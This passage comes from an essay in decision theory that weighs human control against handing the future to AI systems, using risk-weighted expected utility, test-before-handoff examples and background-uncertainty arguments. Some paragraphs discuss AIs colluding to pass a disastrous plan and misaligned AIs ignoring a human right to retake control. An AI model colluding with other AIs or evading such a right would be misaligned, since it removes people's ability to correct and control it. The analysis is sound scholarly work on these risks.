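Replacing suffering with flourishing is twice as good as replacing it with emptiness for a risk-neutral person, but less than a fifth better for a risk-avoidant person with k = 2, who mainly wants to make the worst outcome less likely. The risk-avoidant person would accept a method that replaced suffering with emptiness if it removed a quarter more of the risk than one that replaced suffering with flourishing.

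Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that threats to the long-run future are hard to eliminate and may return, so extinction might still seem the more effective remedy. They reply that trying to hasten extinction could make misery more likely. Voluntary extinction would need everyone's cooperation, and even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects to fail. The other methods they consider include burning fossil fuels faster, building weapons for a great-power war and rushing toward advanced AI, and any of these might leave survivors in a worse world. In Pettigrew's figures, the gift that hastens extinction lowers the chance of the long miserable future by only about one in a trillion, so an added risk of that size would cancel the benefit.

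Someone who rejects succession because of its suffering tail should likewise look for an arrangement that shrinks the tail and keeps much of the chance of flourishing. Bentham's Bulldog suggests several. After a period of making high-stakes decisions in consultation with AIs, humans could hand over power gradually as evidence of alignment improves. Governments could require the leading AIs from different companies to agree on a plan, and have investigators check for collusion. Humans could also keep the nearby region of space and leave the rest to AIs.

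Each of these helps only with certain risks. Suppose three AIs each have a 5% chance of approving a disastrous plan, and all three must approve it. If their errors are independent, the chance that the plan goes through is about 1 in 8,000. If a flaw in a shared training method causes the errors, the chance is still 5%.

A legal right to take back control protects against the mistakes of well-meaning AIs, because those AIs would honor it. Misaligned AIs might not, and they account for much of the chance of suffering. Humans could use the right to step in before unfeeling machines replaced everyone. If that turned half of succession's 25% chance of an empty world into a chance of a modest future, succession's score at k = 2 would rise by 1.9. Moving half of the 5% chance of suffering to the modest future would raise the score by 5.2, even though it shifts only a fifth as much probability. The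 right also loses its value if humans have spent decades approving AI proposals and no longer know how to run things themselves.

Bentham's Bulldog opposes a permanent human veto, comparing it to letting a complete amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. This comparison is about the average quality of decisions. A risk-avoidant person could accept a lower average if the veto blocked the worst decisions. They could not accept it if humans used the veto to block protections for digital minds, as Bentham's Bulldog fears they would.

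The table adds two compromises to the base case. In one, chance determines whether humans or AIs end up in charge of everything. In the other, each governs half of the universe, and the two halves turn out well or badly independently, which spreads the risk.

| Arrangement | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 2.585 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 16.9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| AI succession | 47.0 | 17.7 | 6.6 |
| Even chance of either | 32.0 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
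| Half the universe each | 32.0 | 15.0 | 9.1 |

At Buchak's limit on reasonable caution, the division beats both original options, because it is very unlikely that both halves will go terribly wrong. The even chance is worse than either original option, because a convex risk function gives the average of two probabilities less weight than the average of their separate weights. A vague compromise that leaves open who holds power can therefore be the worst choice.

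The division in the table gives humans far more than Bentham's Bulldog proposes, which is a tiny share of the universe's resources. That proposal would protect people on Earth but leave the risk of astronomical suffering almost unchanged. AIs bad enough to fill their own half with suffering might also ignore the border. If refusing to hand over power is the only way to reduce the risk of such suffering, the choice is again between the original two options.

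### Waiting for evidence

Under Bentham's Bulldog's conditions for a handoff, humans would in effect test the AIs, handing over power if they passed and keeping it if they failed. For someone who maximizes expected utility, taking a free test before deciding never lowers expected utility, because they would respond to each result as they would have wanted to in advance. Someone who maximizes REU has no such guarantee. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak shows that looking for more evidence can be irrational when the risk of being misled outweighs the gains from accurate evidence.

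For example, suppose human control is certain to bring a modest future, worth 10. The AIs are equally likely to be good, which would lead to a flourishing future (100), or bad, which would lead to a suffering-filled one (−100). A free test identifies either kind correctly 80% of the time. For someone with k = 2, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Without the test, succession scores −100 + 0.5² × 200 = −50. The person keeps human control, which scores 10.
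2. If the AIs pass, they are 80% likely to be good. Succession now scores −100 + 0.8² × 200 = 28, so the person hands over power.
3. Before the test, the person can foresee all this. They have a 10% chance of suffering after a misleading pass, a 50% chance of a modest future and a 40% chance of a flourishing one. The plan scores −100 + 0.9² × 110 + 0.4² × 90 = 3.5.

The person would therefore rather not see the result. A risk-neutral person would gain from seeing it, since the same plan raises expected utility from 10 to 35. At k = 2, the 10% chance of suffering has a weight of 0.19 and the 40% chance of flourishing only 0.16. After a pass, flourishing is likely enough to keep most of its weight, so the person makes a choice they would have rejected beforehand.

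A test that was right less than about 74% of the time would do no harm, because a pass would not persuade the person to hand over power. A test that was right more than about 85% of the time would be worth having. Tests between these thresholds are harmful because a pass would persuade the person to hand over power, even though the test is not accurate enough to justify the risk. The person could avoid this harm by committing in advance to keep human control whatever the result.

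Without such a commitment, a risk-avoidant opponent of succession may prefer a permanent ban to a delay for more research. The effect is the opposite for someone who would otherwise hand over power immediately, because waiting for a test lowers their risk of a bad succession, whereas it raises the opponent's. If the AIs were 80% likely to be good before any test, immediate succession would score 28 at k = 2, and waiting for the same test would score 38. Under risk neutrality, the score would rise only from 60 to 63.

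Waiting may have its own risks, however. Bentham's Bulldog worries that trying to prevent a handoff in the short term makes it less likely ever to happen, and points out that humans have kept harmful institutions for very long periods. In the last example, the risk-neutral person should wait only if the delay has less than about a 2% chance of leading to a suffering-filled future. At k = 2, the limit is nearly 4%.

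Some philosophers think it counts seriously against REU that it can recommend avoiding free evidence. In *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable when the aim is to form accurate beliefs. Buchak defends avoiding evidence by appealing to the danger that it will mislead.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case in which that defense isn't available. There are two planets, ours and another. There is a 30% chance that all civilizations become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that they all become utopias, worth 100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. Someone with k = 2 thinks the gamble is not worth taking on either planet. Humanity can die out now, or wait to see whether it becomes possible to reach the other planet and prevent a civilization there. The chance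 that this becomes possible is 50%.

Waiting carries no penalty and might prevent a gamble that this person rejects, yet it scores −15.5, compared with −2 for dying out now. Waiting adds the possibility that both planets end up empty, which ranks between the dystopia and the utopia. This reduces the weight of the dystopia from 0.51 to 0.28, but it reduces the weight of the utopia more, from 0.49 to 0.12. A person who wanted only to prevent suffering would have a reason to wait, so risk-avoidance and a special concern for suffering can lead to different choices.

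The case matters for succession because delay may provide an ability, such as a reliable method of correcting AIs, as well as information. REU can undervalue that ability when its most likely result is in the middle of the ranking.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

If total value is what matters morally, each ranked outcome should be a whole universe, including any distant civilizations that our choices will never affect. Under expected utility, the value of those civilizations cancels when we compare options. Under REU, it cancels if we know how much there is, but uncertainty about it can change the verdict.

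Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, bases an argument on stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. On almost every theory of choice, including REU, one should prefer the dominant gamble. An act with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death does not dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is more likely to avoid a loss. A risk-avoidant person may therefore refuse to act.

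Suppose we also have wide, independent uncertainty about the value of everything else in the universe. For any total value we choose, the act raises the universe past that total if the act succeeds and the rest of the universe falls short by up to two lives. It lowers the universe below that total if the act fails and the rest exceeds the total by up to one life. When the uncertainty is spread widely enough, the value of the rest is about twice as likely to fall in the first range as in the second, whatever the total. The act then makes the universe more likely to reach any given total, so refusing it violates dominance.

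Expected value and dominance can nearly agree even when this uncertainty is small. Tarsney supposes that we are 95% confident that the value of everything else lies within 500 lives of a central estimate. If the act still has a 50% chance of causing one death, expected value favors it once the chance of saving two lives exceeds 25%, and dominance requires it above about 25.2%. The two agree much less closely for remote chances of enormous benefits. If the act might save 2,000 lives, expected value requires a chance of only 0.025%, but dominance requires about 0.3%.

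Economists have proved general versions of this result. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, show that whenever one gamble has a higher average than another, some independent background risk makes it dominant. The background risk must have thick tails, which means that very large gains and losses do not become improbable too quickly. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, show how much background risk is enough. They measure the riskiness of a gamble X by the number R that solves

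average of e^(−X/R) = 1.

Accepting a gamble with a positive average dominates rejecting it if R is no greater than the "exponential size" of the background risk, which measures how slowly the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. An even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 meets this condition if the person's wealth already has a suitable distribution with a standard deviation of about $200.

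To apply this condition to succession, suppose human control guarantees a modest future worth 10, while succession has a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of −100. Succession has the higher expected utility, 20 to 10, but at k = 2 it scores −28. Compared with human control, it gains 90 or loses 110, so its riskiness is about 490. Suppose also that the value of the rest of the universe follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fairly thick tails. A standard deviation of about 690, roughly seven times the value of the flourishing future, is then enough to make succession dominant.

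Growing background uncertainty would change the base case in the same direction. Succession's lead at k = 2 would rise from 10.8 toward its expected-utility lead of 30.1. At k = 3, where human control is ahead, succession would eventually overtake it.

Tarsney gives several reasons to expect thick-tailed uncertainty about the value elsewhere in the universe. Nobody knows an upper limit on the universe's size, and anyone who gives even a little credence to a thick-tailed distribution ends up with thick tails overall. It is harder to show that the uncertainty is large enough. Tarsney treats a billion happy lives as a conservative minimum, but he cites an estimate that our own civilization could support 10^52 lives. An uncertainty of a billion lives would not noticeably affect a choice with those stakes. The argument works only if the value of the rest of the universe is several times more uncertain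 than the value at stake here. This is plausible if the universe contains many other civilizations, but not if we are nearly alone. Tarsney says little about the possibility that the universe is infinite.

### When the uncertainty is shared

Tarsney's argument also assumes that the value of everything else is independent of how our choice turns out. Uncertainty about what has value breaks this assumption. If digital minds suffer under the conditions that AIs would create here, they probably suffer in similar civilizations elsewhere. If the existence of unfeeling machines has no value, that is true in every galaxy. Rethink Priorities models animal minds this way, with hens or shrimp sentient in some states of the world and not in others.

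Return to the succession gamble with a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of −100. Suppose AI civilizations elsewhere have a total value of V if AIs here would flourish and −V if they would suffer. At k = 2, the scores are

human control: 10 − 0.28 × V,

succession: −28 − 0.28 × V.

Human control leads by 38 however large V is. The rest of the universe turns out well exactly when succession does, so it never offsets a bad result here.

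The real uncertainty probably has both shared and independent parts, and a large enough independent part would still make succession dominant. In this example, if V is large, that requires the independent part's standard deviation to be about 14 times the shared part's. Learning that the universe is huge doesn't settle which part is larger, because more civilizations increase both the total at stake in every shared question about their value and the number of separate ways they might differ.

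A risk-avoidant person could also refuse to count anything beyond our own future. Mu and colleagues call judging a gamble apart from a person's other risks "narrow framing", and think it explains why people turn down small favorable bets. In one survey they cite, 71% of a bank's wealthy clients rejected a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or winning $550. Under narrow framing, REU again recommends caution about succession, but someone who cares about total value may then choose an option that is less likely than another to reach any given total.

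Tarsney finds it surprising that distant galaxies could affect what we ought to do, and tries to make it intuitive with the case of Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But if a magic box will later add or subtract a random number of years, typically in the thousands, the first option no longer guarantees 100 happy years, and the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100.

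### One choice among many

A person's other decisions are another source of background risk. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time, once they consider the whole series of choices they face. The reasoning is the same as for Buchak's repeated coin tosses.

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves results of this kind for REU but denies that they make risk aversion pointless. If one option has a higher expected value than another, REU with a continuous risk function will favor it when enough other risky choices follow, but the number needed may be very large. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. Wilkinson says that for k = 2, 11 repetitions are needed before REU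 favors the gamble, but this seems to be a mistake. Over 11 rounds, the gamble has about a 90% chance of curing nobody and scores 1.1, against 11 for the sure cures. The correct number is about 320,000, which strengthens Wilkinson's point.

Repetition also never makes a risk-avoidant person willing to take the riskier of two options with the same expected value. And for any fixed series of later choices, REU and expected value can still give conflicting verdicts on a decision with high enough stakes. The effect of repetition also depends on how people should plan. Under "resolute choice", each decision follows the plan that is best for the whole series. Someone who instead looks only at the choices still ahead has fewer and fewer of them to spread the risk over, and must judge the last one on its own.

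Succession has several of these features. The stakes are far higher than in any other decision humans are likely to face, so their later choices could hardly make up for a bad result. If AIs made all the important decisions afterwards, succession would also be one of the last important decisions humans made. The long-run argument therefore gives a risk-avoidant person little reason to accept succession, even if it gives them good reason to be risk-neutral about charitable donations.

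This defense may not be open to people who accept evidential decision theory, which judges acts by what they are evidence for as well as what they cause. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that the theory implies risk neutrality in moral decisions, on plausible assumptions about the world.
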